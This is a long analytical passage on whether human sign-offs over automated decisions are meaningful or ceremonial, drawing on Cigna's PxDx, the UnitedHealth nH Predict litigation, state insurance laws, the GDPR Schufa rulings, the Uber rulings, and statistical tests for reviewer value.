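Rucker and Armstrong obtained Cigna's spreadsheets for January and February 2022. Each type of case had a "handle time", which was four minutes for a prior authorization and two to five minutes for most drug requests. Cigna said these were the average times its doctors took, while Day and others said they were limits. Each doctor also had a score, and for 87% of the doctors the reporters could reproduce it exactly by multiplying the cases handled by their handle times and dividing by the hours worked.

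By this formula, a doctor who spends eight minutes on each four-minute case scores 50%. In October 2020 Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70% and warned that she could lose her job. At the 2022 handle times, a doctor who took no breaks could spend about 5 minutes and 43 seconds on each prior authorization and still score 70%.

Day was slow because she read the files, and she found mistakes in them that no doctor could have caught without looking. A nurse had entered a mother's name instead of her newborn's on a request for an epilepsy evaluation. Another had recommended denying a neck ultrasound when the injury was to the hip. In an appeal, Day found that a patient whose file indicated a sexually transmitted disease actually had toenail fungus.

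Careful review sometimes went against patients' requests. Earlier in her career, Day had noticed doctors prescribing a costly immune treatment to people who didn't need it. She wrote a policy restricting its use, which she said saved Cigna millions of dollars.

Cigna described Day as a disgruntled former employee. It said it didn't allow doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation, had never heard of "click and close", and used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing. It also argued, reasonably, that a doctor in a hurry would do better to approve everything, because refusals need more research and a letter. Another former medical director said a hurried doctor would do better to refuse, because the nurses had already written the justification. Cigna could settle this by publishing how long its doctors spend on approvals and on refusals.

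The handle times and scores come from Cigna's own spreadsheets, though Cigna says the reporters' copy is inaccurate. Emails and a recorded call support Day's account of the pressure to speed up. In a 2019 email, her boss wrote that case volume was a factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna denies that it ties doctors' pay to refusals or handle times. The claim that other doctors often signed without reading is based on what Day and other former medical directors remember.

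Nurses, not a model, made the recommendations in these cases. Overload is the first reason Aghion and Tirole give for a boss losing real authority, and it works the same way whether the subordinate is a nurse or a model. Day kept her real authority by refusing to work faster, but the pressure made her ill, and she left in 2022.

### What the UnitedHealth lawsuit has established

A lawsuit against another large insurer, UnitedHealth, concerns a more sophisticated tool called nH Predict, which predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs, including the estate of a patient named Gene Lokken, allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used the tool to refuse coverage that patients were entitled to under their policies.

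The policy documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the case depends on who had real authority over those decisions. UnitedHealth says the plaintiffs start from a "faulty premise" because it doesn't use nH Predict to decide coverage. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left that question for later and ordered the company to produce documents that could help answer it.

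These include records of how the tool works, what UnitedHealth expected to gain from it, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw it. The court also ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the staff who made recommendations about patients' care were evaluated, paid and disciplined. Those could show whether staff had reason to follow the prediction, as Day's spreadsheets showed a reason to work fast. But UnitedHealth doesn't have to reveal the source code, and it showed that naviHealth uses nH Predict for nursing facilities but not for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term hospitals.

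The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account but doesn't prove it, because UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures along with the tool, and any of them could have raised the rate. Better evidence would be how often staff departed from the prediction, and what happened to them when they did.

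The court had not decided these questions by September 2026. Its *Scheduling Order* (2026), issued that month, let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until mid-October to name their experts.

### What courts and regulators did about PxDx

Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in July 2023. They alleged that Cigna's plans promised a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, but that PxDx had decided instead. Cigna pointed out that, by the patients' own account, its doctors were the ones using the system to refuse claims.

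The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that defence in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It found that Cigna could not reasonably read the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". This was a ruling on what the plan means. The court had to accept most of the patients' allegations as true at that stage, so it did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had merely pushed a button.

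The patients also lost important parts of the case. The court dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits, in part because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Cigna showed that three of the six patients, including the lead plaintiff, had never had a claim refused through PxDx.

In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) also denied the patients' claim that PxDx is an "algorithm". It is one in the ordinary sense, since it applies a fixed rule to codes, but the distinction could matter under laws that mention only AI. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and the court had set the trial for November 2027.

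Regulators have been less visible. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's results would have trouble complying with state law. A congressional committee and the federal Department of Labor opened inquiries. Rucker and Armstrong reported that the department was still looking into such practices in April 2024.

Connecticut had already inspected Cigna's reviews before the story came out. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Market Conduct Report of CIGNA Health Management, Inc* (2022) covers 182 files from late 2020. The examiners found four late decisions and several faulty letters, and Cigna paid a fine of $8,500. Their only recommendation specific to PxDx was to move a paragraph in Cigna's refusal letters. The report doesn't mention how long doctors spent on the claims. An examiner who checks deadlines and letters can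 easily miss that a doctor signed a denial without opening the file, because the paperwork looks the same either way.

### What state laws require of the doctor

Well before the PxDx story, California required a licensed physician or another competent health professional to make denials on medical grounds, according to a State Assembly analysis. The patients suing Cigna accuse it of breaking that law. A later California law, SB 1120, added rules on insurers' use of AI and other software.

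Other states followed. Four passed laws in 2025 against using AI to refuse care on medical grounds, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven more in 2026 and counts over a dozen states with rules of some kind. Many of these laws bar insurers from relying on AI alone, which a quick signature might satisfy. Some go further:

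| Law | Decisions it covers | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona HB 2175 | medical refusals of claims and prior authorizations | review each one individually and use independent medical judgment |
| Utah SB 319 | prior authorizations | use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |
| Washington SB 5395 | prior authorizations | consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances |
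| Colorado HB 26-1139 | medical refusals where the insurer uses an AI system | review and approve the refusal, with the competence to judge the clinical issues |
| Indiana HB 1271 | automated changes that reduce what a claim pays | read the patient's medical record first |

Arizona's law would apply most directly to PxDx, because it requires a medical director to "individually review" each claim denied on medical grounds, and a doctor who signs 50 denials at once can hardly be doing that. The law also forbids relying solely on "any other source", so it covers a nurse's recommendation as well as a computer's.

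The other laws might not cover PxDx. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes the Washington and Utah rules as applying to prior authorization, but PxDx handles bills for care patients have already received. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, applies to an "artificial intelligence system", and Cigna would presumably argue that software that matches codes isn't one. Indiana avoided that problem by covering any automated process, as Mondaq's *State legislatures consider oversight of artificial intelligence in health insurance decisions* explains, but its law applies only to cuts to a claim.

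Texas law restricts the software more than the doctor. According to the American Medical Association, the law bars an automated system from making a refusal "wholly or partly". Read strictly, that could rule out software that picks the claims for a doctor to refuse, even if the doctor reads every file.

State laws also generally don't govern Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare. The Senate's investigation of UnitedHealth was about these plans. Since 2024, federal rules have required the insurers that offer them to consider each patient's circumstances and have a clinician review refusals.

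So some laws go beyond requiring a doctor and specify what the doctor must look at, or that the judgement must be the doctor's own. But none of the requirements described above sets a minimum time per case or limits how many cases a doctor may decide in a day. A minimum time would be a crude rule anyway, since a doctor can leave a file open without reading it.

Reporting rules could help regulators enforce the standard. Maryland now collects quarterly figures on refusals, and its commissioner can investigate a sharp rise. Washington requires insurers to report the percentage of their prior authorization refusals that involved AI. These figures don't show how often a doctor looked at a proposed refusal and decided to pay.

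## Why was the human signature kept, and what do courts now require of it?

Cigna's doctors signed denials partly because many states required that a doctor make the denial. A legal duty like this is the simplest reason for a firm to keep a signatory whose judgement it no longer uses. Lloyd's requires an active underwriter even for a syndicate whose quotes come from an algorithm, and an SEC rule required Knight Capital's chief executive to certify its risk controls every year. These rules give someone formal authority and make that person answerable for the result, but can't guarantee that the person controls the result.

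A signature can also reassure customers, as Midland's token lending limit for a branch manager may have done. A patient who gets a refusal letter signed by a doctor will probably assume the doctor considered the case.

### Calling the result an opinion

Rating agencies also had a legal use for their committees. In American lawsuits, they argued that a rating is an opinion about a matter of public interest, so the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers it much as it covers a newspaper editorial.

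This defence sometimes worked. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Moody's after a Colorado school district sued over an unfavourable article about its bonds. But in 2009 a federal judge in New York rejected it in a case brought by Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and other investors, because the agencies had given the ratings to a select group of investors and not to the public.

The defence that a rating is an opinion doesn't strictly depend on who produced the rating. But an opinion needs someone to hold it, and a rating is easier to call an opinion if a committee voted on it than if it came directly from a simulation.

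The argument failed for S&P in Australia. Jagot accepted that the AAA rating expressed an opinion, but found that it also implied that S&P had reasonable grounds for the opinion and had taken reasonable care in forming it.

A German regional court was even less receptive when a woman sued the credit bureau Schufa. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), LG Bayreuth held that a credit score is a factual claim, not a protected opinion, contrary to earlier rulings by Germany's highest civil court. It reasoned that computer programs have no right to free expression. Schufa had also said its scores came from a scientifically sound procedure, which made it harder to defend them as opinion.

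### Someone to blame

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

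Citigroup's mistaken $444 billion order partly fits Elish's account, because the misleading screen and the missing hard block were not the trader's fault. But the trader could have cancelled the order at either of two warnings, and so had more control than the account assumes. The regulators also put most of the blame on the bank, but they had the power to reconstruct the whole morning. A manager or journalist with less information might have blamed only the trader.

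Blame worked differently in British bank branches, where the score protected managers who followed it and only those who overrode it were exposed.

So a signatory can be useful as someone to blame, but none of these cases shows that a firm kept one for that purpose.

### How European law rewarded firms for adding a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

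A firm may make such a decision only if it needs to for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, it must provide safeguards, which normally include the person's right to have a human intervene, to put their case and to contest the decision. The person can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

Suppose two lenders use the same scorecard and both refuse Ann, who scored 41 when the cut-off was 45. At the first lender, software sends the refusal, so Ann can ask for an explanation and a human review. At the second, a clerk spends two seconds glancing at the screen and clicking "confirm". If that click counts as human involvement, Article 22 doesn't apply and Ann loses these protections.

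Noguera (2024) writes in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* that companies generally believed a human final step kept them outside Article 22, even if the decision relied heavily on a score.

European data protection regulators had tried to prevent this in guidance finalised in 2018, which said that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person overseeing a decision had to have the authority and competence to change it, and had to consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applied automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the regulators would still treat the decision as solely automated.

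That last example nearly meets the definition of a ceremonial sign-off, but someone outside the firm, such as Ann, cannot know how much influence the clerk had.

### The Schufa judgment

Schufa holds data on more than 68 million people in Germany, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. Schufa sells scores to banks, phone companies and other businesses but doesn't lend money itself.

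A woman known in court papers as OQ applied for a loan, and the lender refused her after receiving negative information from Schufa. She asked Schufa what data it held about her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. Schufa told her that her score was 85.96% and described its methods in general terms. It refused to reveal which facts it had used or how it weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and its business partners made the decisions.

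OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which sided with Schufa. She then went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

On 7 December 2023 the court answered that it could. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges went through the three conditions in Article 22:

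1. There must be a decision. The judges read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Schufa's software calculated the score, so this was easy.
3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that if a consumer's score was too low, the bank refused the loan "in almost all cases".

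The score played a "determining role", so the judges treated calculating it as the decision. Schufa could calculate it only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applied.

The judges also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank counted as making a decision, Schufa would have no duty to explain the score. The bank might have that duty, but it generally wouldn't know how Schufa had calculated the score, so it couldn't give OQ the explanation she had a right to.

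Noguera writes that a bank employee made the final decision to refuse the loan. In their judgment, the judges didn't discuss what that employee read, how long they took or whether they were competent to disagree. Since the judges had found that Schufa made the automated decision, the employee's later decision could not make it less automated.

### What "in almost all cases" can prove

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, 100 of them from people with poor scores. It refuses 97 of these 100, and its loan officers decide the other 900 mainly on other grounds. The score determines nearly all the decisions about people with poor scores, who are the most likely to need Article 22, even though it seems to determine only about a tenth of decisions across the whole bank.

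However, a refusal rate of 97% doesn't show that the officers ignored the files, because officers who studied all 100 and happened to agree with the score on 97 would produce the same figure. The Court of Justice didn't have to decide which had happened, because the court in Wiesbaden had already stated in its question that the bank drew strongly on the score. Later courts had to work out how anyone could prove such reliance.

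In Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), Nathan Genicot welcomed the ruling but pointed out that the same score could count as a decision when one bank uses it and not when another does. Schufa has to give people certain information before it processes their data, when it can't yet know how a future buyer will use the score. Genicot suggested treating every credit bureau score as a decision. He noted that American credit bureaus must disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how anyone uses the scores.

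Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, thought the judgment rested on a "questionable premise". In their experience, credit bureaus' contracts typically require lenders to consider factors other than the score when making a decision.

Genicot's objection is the stronger of the two. A contract shows what a lender promised to do, which may differ from what its staff do with a few hundred small loan applications a day. At the large European bank that Berg and colleagues studied, loan officers could not override a rejection by a system that partly used a Schufa score.

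### How a refused customer can prove it

In the Bayreuth case, the woman had applied to several banks for consumer loans, generally of €2,500 or €3,000, and all had refused her, mostly without giving a reason. Schufa argued that she had to prove its score was decisive in each case, and said it had contractually forbidden its customers to process the score automatically.

The court went through the list of enquiries with the woman one by one. It then presumed that the score had been decisive, since the banks had paid for it, and left Schufa to prove otherwise. LG Bayreuth thought it would be "highly unusual" for a lender in a largely automated mass business to check a refusal individually after a bad Schufa report. Schufa offered no evidence of how its customers decided. The court awarded her €3,000 in damages.

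It also ordered Schufa to tell her, for each piece of data, what her score would have been without it. This kind of explanation is useful because she could see which entry had lowered her score.

Other German courts were much stricter. Two months later, OLG Nürnberg (2025), the higher regional court in Nuremberg, put the burden of proof on the customer. In its view, a mere possibility that the score had influenced the lender was not enough.

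Germany's Federal Court of Justice settled the question on 21 October 2026. Pfitzer (2026) describes the lead case in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*. A man had received a letter from Schufa listing the scores it had sent out over the previous year. For enquiries from a single bank, his estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter didn't explain why.

The court held that the customer still has to prove that the score affected him significantly, but it made this much easier. He needs to show that Schufa sent a score to a company and that the company decided against him at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless Schufa casts doubt on this.

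Schufa's side pointed out that German banking law requires banks to assess creditworthiness for themselves. The court replied that this duty does not show how much weight the score has in practice. This is the distinction between formal and real authority, and the same reply would also answer Boardman and Lölfing's point about contracts.

Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, compares the presumption to lightning and thunder, because the court infers that a score caused a refusal if the refusal closely followed it. Before this, banks and Schufa could each say the other was responsible.

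The ruling was formally a win for Schufa, because the court overturned the judgment against it and sent the case back to Dresden. Customers have no right to a detailed explanation of a score that nobody has used against them. Hubrig objects that people can see how the algorithm works only after they have lost the loan or the flat. This is a drawback, since someone who learned about a misleading entry earlier could avoid the refusal. The drawback is limited, because people can already ask what data Schufa holds and have errors corrected.

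When the right does apply, Schufa has to explain how it assessed and weighted the different types of data, and account for obvious discrepancies such as the man's very different scores. It doesn't have to disclose a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation.

The presumption may also lead to better evidence about human involvement. To rebut it, Schufa would presumably want the bank to show that it had refused the customer for another reason or often lends to people with similar scores. A bank could show neither if it had never recorded its officers' reasons.

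### What German lawmakers did

The Wiesbaden court had doubted whether Germany's existing law on scoring was enough to authorise Schufa's scores. The government drafted a replacement in 2024. According to *Faires und transparentes Bonitäts-Scoring gesetzlich verankern*, a submission by the German consumer federation vzbv, the draft would have let people contest a score, state their case and get a decision from a human. Parliament's term ended before the draft passed.

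The next parliament adopted a new rule, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, on 17 April 2026, and it took effect on 20 November. The rule replaces the old provision and creates an exception to Article 22 for scoring (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz*, 2026). The technology industry association Bitkom (2026) complained that an earlier version banned all use of address data. It also argued that the rule went further than the Schufa judgment, which had concerned only scores from outside agencies.

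Lawmakers therefore chose to permit automated scoring under conditions, rather than rely on a bank employee to make it less automatic. This seems sensible if the employee hardly ever disagrees with the score, because the employee's review would then improve few decisions, while conditions on the data can improve every score.

Schufa also changed its method in March 2026, when it introduced a new score. The score has twelve published criteria, according to *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026).

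### The Uber and Ola rulings

The Court of Justice could decide the Schufa case without examining the role of the human at the end of the process. An appeal court in Amsterdam had examined that role eight months earlier, in April 2023.

Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. It said a specialist team investigated each case and two members had to agree before it dismissed a driver. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge these employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before dismissing them. The court concluded that the human involvement was not much more than symbolic.

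The same court also ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company, over penalties that its system automatically deducted from drivers' earnings. That case was easier because there was no human review to assess.

Uber's procedure looked better on paper than many sign-offs in finance, since it required two people to agree. But the court wanted evidence of what those people knew and did, and it expected Uber to provide it because Uber, unlike the drivers, had that evidence.

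### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since amended it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

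The Act also relaxes the old restriction. A firm can generally automate a decision fully unless the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health records. If it does automate the decision, it has to tell people about it, let them respond and contest it, and give them access to a human.

This weakens a lender's incentive to employ a clerk who only clicks "confirm", because the lender can now lawfully do without one. Some incentive remains, because the lender would still escape the safeguards if the clerk's involvement counted as meaningful. The safeguards also direct human effort to the cases customers dispute, which may be more useful than a glance at every file. But they help only people who complain, and Cigna expected appeals against only 5% of its PxDx refusals.

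### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Another article requires firms using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

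The Act originally required these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

Article 14 would have dealt with some of the failures described earlier. Citigroup's trader, for example, needed a screen that showed the order's value correctly, though this is only an illustration because the Act's high-risk list doesn't cover trading systems. But the article is mainly about what the overseer is able to do, so an employee could have excellent training, a clear screen and a working override button without ever using the button.

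### Which tests would catch a ceremonial sign-off?

The table shows how each test would treat sign-offs like those in two earlier cases: the Cigna doctors who signed refusals in batches, and the Barclays manager who could override Lending Advisor only at his own risk. The comparison is hypothetical because none of these European rules applied to either case.

| Test | What it mainly examines | Doctors signing batches | Manager afraid to override |
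|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators' 2018 guidance | authority, competence and actual influence | caught | caught if someone checks his influence |
| Schufa judgment | how strongly the outcome depends on the score | caught | caught |
| Amsterdam ruling on Uber | evidence of reviewers' knowledge and work | caught | might pass |
| UK Act of 2025 | whether involvement is meaningful, including reliance on profiling | probably caught | unclear |
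| Article 14 of the AI Act | whether people are able to understand and override the system | might pass | would probably pass |

None of the tests sets a minimum time. Time would be useful evidence in the doctors' case, because nobody can review a medical file in 1.2 seconds. It would be of little use in the case of the manager, who might have spent an hour with a customer and still followed the program.

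Competence is also easy to overrate. Cigna's doctors were qualified to judge the claims, and the Barclays manager had years of experience. A firm could pass a test of competence by hiring more competent people, and still give them no time or no reason to disagree.

The power to change a decision matters more, but it depends on what happens to people who use it. A court that looked only at the manager's job description would find that he had this power. To learn how freely he could use it, the court would have to ask how using it had affected his colleagues' careers.

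The Schufa approach looks at outcomes, so it avoids these difficulties and would cover both sign-offs. Its weakness is that it could also cover the sign-off of a careful officer who reads every file and nearly always agrees with a very good score. By the definition used here, her sign-off may be ceremonial too, but the firm hasn't done anything wrong by employing her.

It could also be too lenient on people who disagree with a model for bad reasons. The professionals in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues rejected so much of the model's advice that a court could hardly have called it decisive, yet most would have done better if they had followed it.

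## How can one tell whether a sign-off is ceremonial?

A sign-off is ceremonial if removing it would leave the decisions unchanged, so the obvious test is to remove it and see whether they change. Firms rarely try this, often because a law requires the signature. Courts, regulators and auditors usually have to rely on indirect evidence, and the easiest kind to count is the override rate.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

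Suppose a model makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 500 of them wrong. Dora and Eric each review all 10,000 and override 200. Dora studies the files, and her overrides correct 150 errors and reverse 50 correct decisions. Eric picks his overrides at random. Since only one decision in 20 is wrong, he corrects about 10 errors and reverses about 190 correct decisions.

| | Dora | Eric |
|---|---|---|
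| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors corrected | 150 | 10 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 50 | 190 |
| Errors left at the end | 400 | 680 |
| Net gain | 100 | −180 |

The firm would be better off with no reviewer at all than with Eric, but the override rate can't tell him apart from Dora. A better measure is

(errors corrected − right decisions spoiled) ÷ cases,

which is 1% for Dora and −1.8% for Eric.

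If o is the override rate and p is the share of overrides that correct an error, the same measure equals o(2p − 1). So overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them are right. A higher override rate makes a good reviewer more useful and a bad one more harmful. The frequent upward adjustments to CDO ratings before 2008 are an example of harmful overrides.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. Suppose a loan officer refuses 200 loans that the model would have approved. Forty of those borrowers would have defaulted, costing the bank $5,000 each, and the other 160 would have earned it $500 each. The officer has made 120 more mistakes than corrections but saved the bank $120,000.

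An override rate of zero is more suspicious than one of 2%, but it doesn't prove that the operator isn't reviewing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, goes too far when it argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate "is not reviewing". If the machine errs once in 1,000 cases and the operator has seen 300, there was probably no error to find. The operator may also read everything carefully and still be unable to spot the mistakes. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against inferring good supervision from a high correction rate, and recommends reading some of the cases.

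### Did the reviewer know better, or give way?

Studies of how people use AI advice have the same problem. Many report how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer, but neither figure depends on whether the AI was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, which roughly means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

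The traditional way to tell whether a sign-off is ceremonial is to count how often the person accepts wrong advice (over-reliance) and rejects right advice (under-reliance). Dora accepted the model's advice in 350 of the 500 cases where it was wrong, and rejected it in 50 cases where it was right. But these counts can't show whether the model misled her, because she might have made the same 350 mistakes on her own.

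Many recent experiments therefore ask people to decide before they see the advice and again afterwards. They then look only at cases where the person and the AI first disagreed, because, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains, the other cases don't clearly show reliance on the system. This gives two measures:

- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person keeps the right answer.
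- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switches to the right answer.

Suppose Dora decides first. In 300 of the 500 cases where the model is wrong, her own answer is right, and she keeps it in 150 of them. Her relative self-reliance is 50%. In 500 of the 9,500 cases where the model is right, her own answer is wrong, and she switches in 450. Her relative AI reliance is 90%. If she never changes an answer that already matches the model's, her net gain is

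50% × 300 − 10% × 500 = 100,

the same as before.

This calculation separates two kinds of ceremonial sign-off that look identical in a record of approvals. One signatory may rarely know better than the model, so there are few cases in which only she is right. Another may often know better but always defer to it, so her relative self-reliance is close to zero. Better information might help the first signatory but not the second, who is afraid to disagree.

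Raees and Papangelis point out some weaknesses in this research. Twenty of the 22 experiments relied on laypeople, and seven used a simulated AI. The measures also require someone to know the right answer, which a lender may not learn for years.

*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deciding when AI agents are reliable enough to use, cites a broader finding that is discouraging about human review. In an analysis of 106 studies, people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. Sometimes the person alone was the better of the two, so this doesn't mean that people usually made the AI's results worse.

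### Time, information and the cost of disagreeing

Review time can expose people who sign without reading, like Cigna's doctors, but not someone who reads the file but follows the score out of fear. Averages can also mislead. Suppose Fiona approves 950 files in one second each and spends 20 minutes on each of the other 50, while George spends 61 seconds on every file. Their averages are almost identical. If Fiona picks the right 50 files, she may well be the better reviewer, although her median time of one second looks bad. It is more useful to know whether a signatory slows down for doubtful cases and how she decides which cases are doubtful.

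Another sign is whether the signatory has information that the model lacked, as some suppliers using Credit2B probably did about their obscure customers. A signatory with no extra facts can still help by noticing a typing error or by caring about something the model leaves out, such as whether a loan would be good for the customer. People may also have the right information and not use it, as when the Citigroup trader clicked through warnings. A firm could check by comparing the results of overrides based on outside facts with the results of those based on hunches.

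What happens to people who disagree may matter more than either, as the reprimand at Barclays suggests. An investigator could compare how a bank responds to bad loans made against the score and bad loans that passed it. Suppose ten loans that officers made against the score went bad and the bank disciplined four of the officers, but it disciplined nobody over 400 bad loans that had passed. Officers at that bank would have the right to override the score, but they would risk discipline by using it.

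If the bank has disciplined nobody, that could mean it tolerates disagreement or that nobody disagrees. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for holding organisations accountable for their AI applications, notes that formal oversight can't guarantee that an institution will be willing to accept the consequences of an override.

Part of the extra effort of overriding a score is paperwork, since the OCC had asked banks to record reasons for overrides but not for following the score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a reason for agreement as well. Both choices would then take the same work, though busy people might paste in a standard sentence, much as some of Cigna's doctors reportedly pasted in nurses' recommendations. The book also recommends auditing a sample of agreements, which is sensible because ceremonial sign-offs are mostly agreements.

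### Who sets the rules, and what happens after a refusal

Someone whose signature changes nothing may still control the decisions by controlling the model, as Jim Simons did at Medallion. An investigator should ask who last changed the model's cut-off, who requested the change, and whether the people who sign could have prevented it. If the signatories have no say in the cut-off, they can influence only individual cases. If they do have a say, a low override rate might only mean that they have already set the cut-off where they want it.

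The referral rule also affects the override rate. Suppose the firm sends Dora only the 1,000 most doubtful files, and these include all 200 that she would override. Her override rate rises from 2% to 20%, although she makes the same corrections and the same mistakes. Two firms' override rates are therefore hard to compare unless their referral rules are similar.

The hardest sign to observe is whether refusals change later proposals, as the lending director's did with casino loans. After a signatory leaves, one could check whether the proposals she used to refuse come back.

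People can change a proposal without changing its result. S&P, for example, replaced an assumption its committee had objected to and still arrived at a AAA rating. An investigator can check whether developers use the record of overrides when they retrain a model.

### Tests that a firm can run

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to keep humans in control but weaken that control in practice. It recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers could actually change outcomes. Several tests can check this more reliably than the signs above.

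A firm can plant known errors in the queue and count how many the signatory catches. This is especially useful when real errors are rare. If she misses all of 50 planted errors, her true catch rate is probably below 6%.

Such a test can also reveal misplaced confidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI coding agent. They felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

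Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and the firm has to remove them before they affect a customer. They also mainly show whether a signatory notices errors, and one who rejects an obvious planted error might still be afraid to refuse a real loan that the sales team wants.

To test whether a sign-off is ceremonial, a firm can hide the model's recommendation in a random sample of cases and compare the decisions with those made when the signatory saw it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind on bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge had to decide whether an arrested person must deposit cash or could go free on a promise to return. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment scored the person's risk from their age and criminal history, and its scores led to a recommendation.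 The judge saw the assessment only in hearings chosen at random.

The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of the 943 cases where the judge didn't see it, and in 24.5% of the 948 cases where the judge did. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18. It didn't improve the judge's error rate, and the formula alone would have made more errors, mostly by requiring cash from people who would have stayed out of trouble. The judge clearly kept real authority, and the formula contributed very little.

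*Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviewed the wider research and found that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The effect may also change with time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

If a bank's officers disagreed with the score on 10% of files when they couldn't see it and on 0.5% when they could, they would be giving up their own judgement in most of the cases where it differed from the score. But asking for a decision before showing the score can itself change how people work. At BancaMia, committees that knew they would soon see a score settled more cases before it appeared.

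A firm can let the model decide a random selection of cases alone and compare their outcomes with those of cases that people reviewed. Lenders never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid, which complicates the comparison. Ben-Michael and colleagues faced the same difficulty with people who had to post cash bail, and random assignment gets around it.

Suppose a lender sends 10,000 applications to a signatory and lets the model decide another 10,000. It makes 8,000 loans in each group. With the signatory, 400 borrowers default and 7,600 repay. Without her, 450 default and 7,550 repay. Let G be the number of applicants in each group who would repay if they got a loan. The errors are the loans that default plus the good applicants whom the lender refused:

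- With the signatory: 400 + (G − 7,600) = G − 7,200
- Without her: 450 + (G − 7,550) = G − 7,100

The lender doesn't know G, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels out. The signatory prevented about 100 errors, as many as Dora did.

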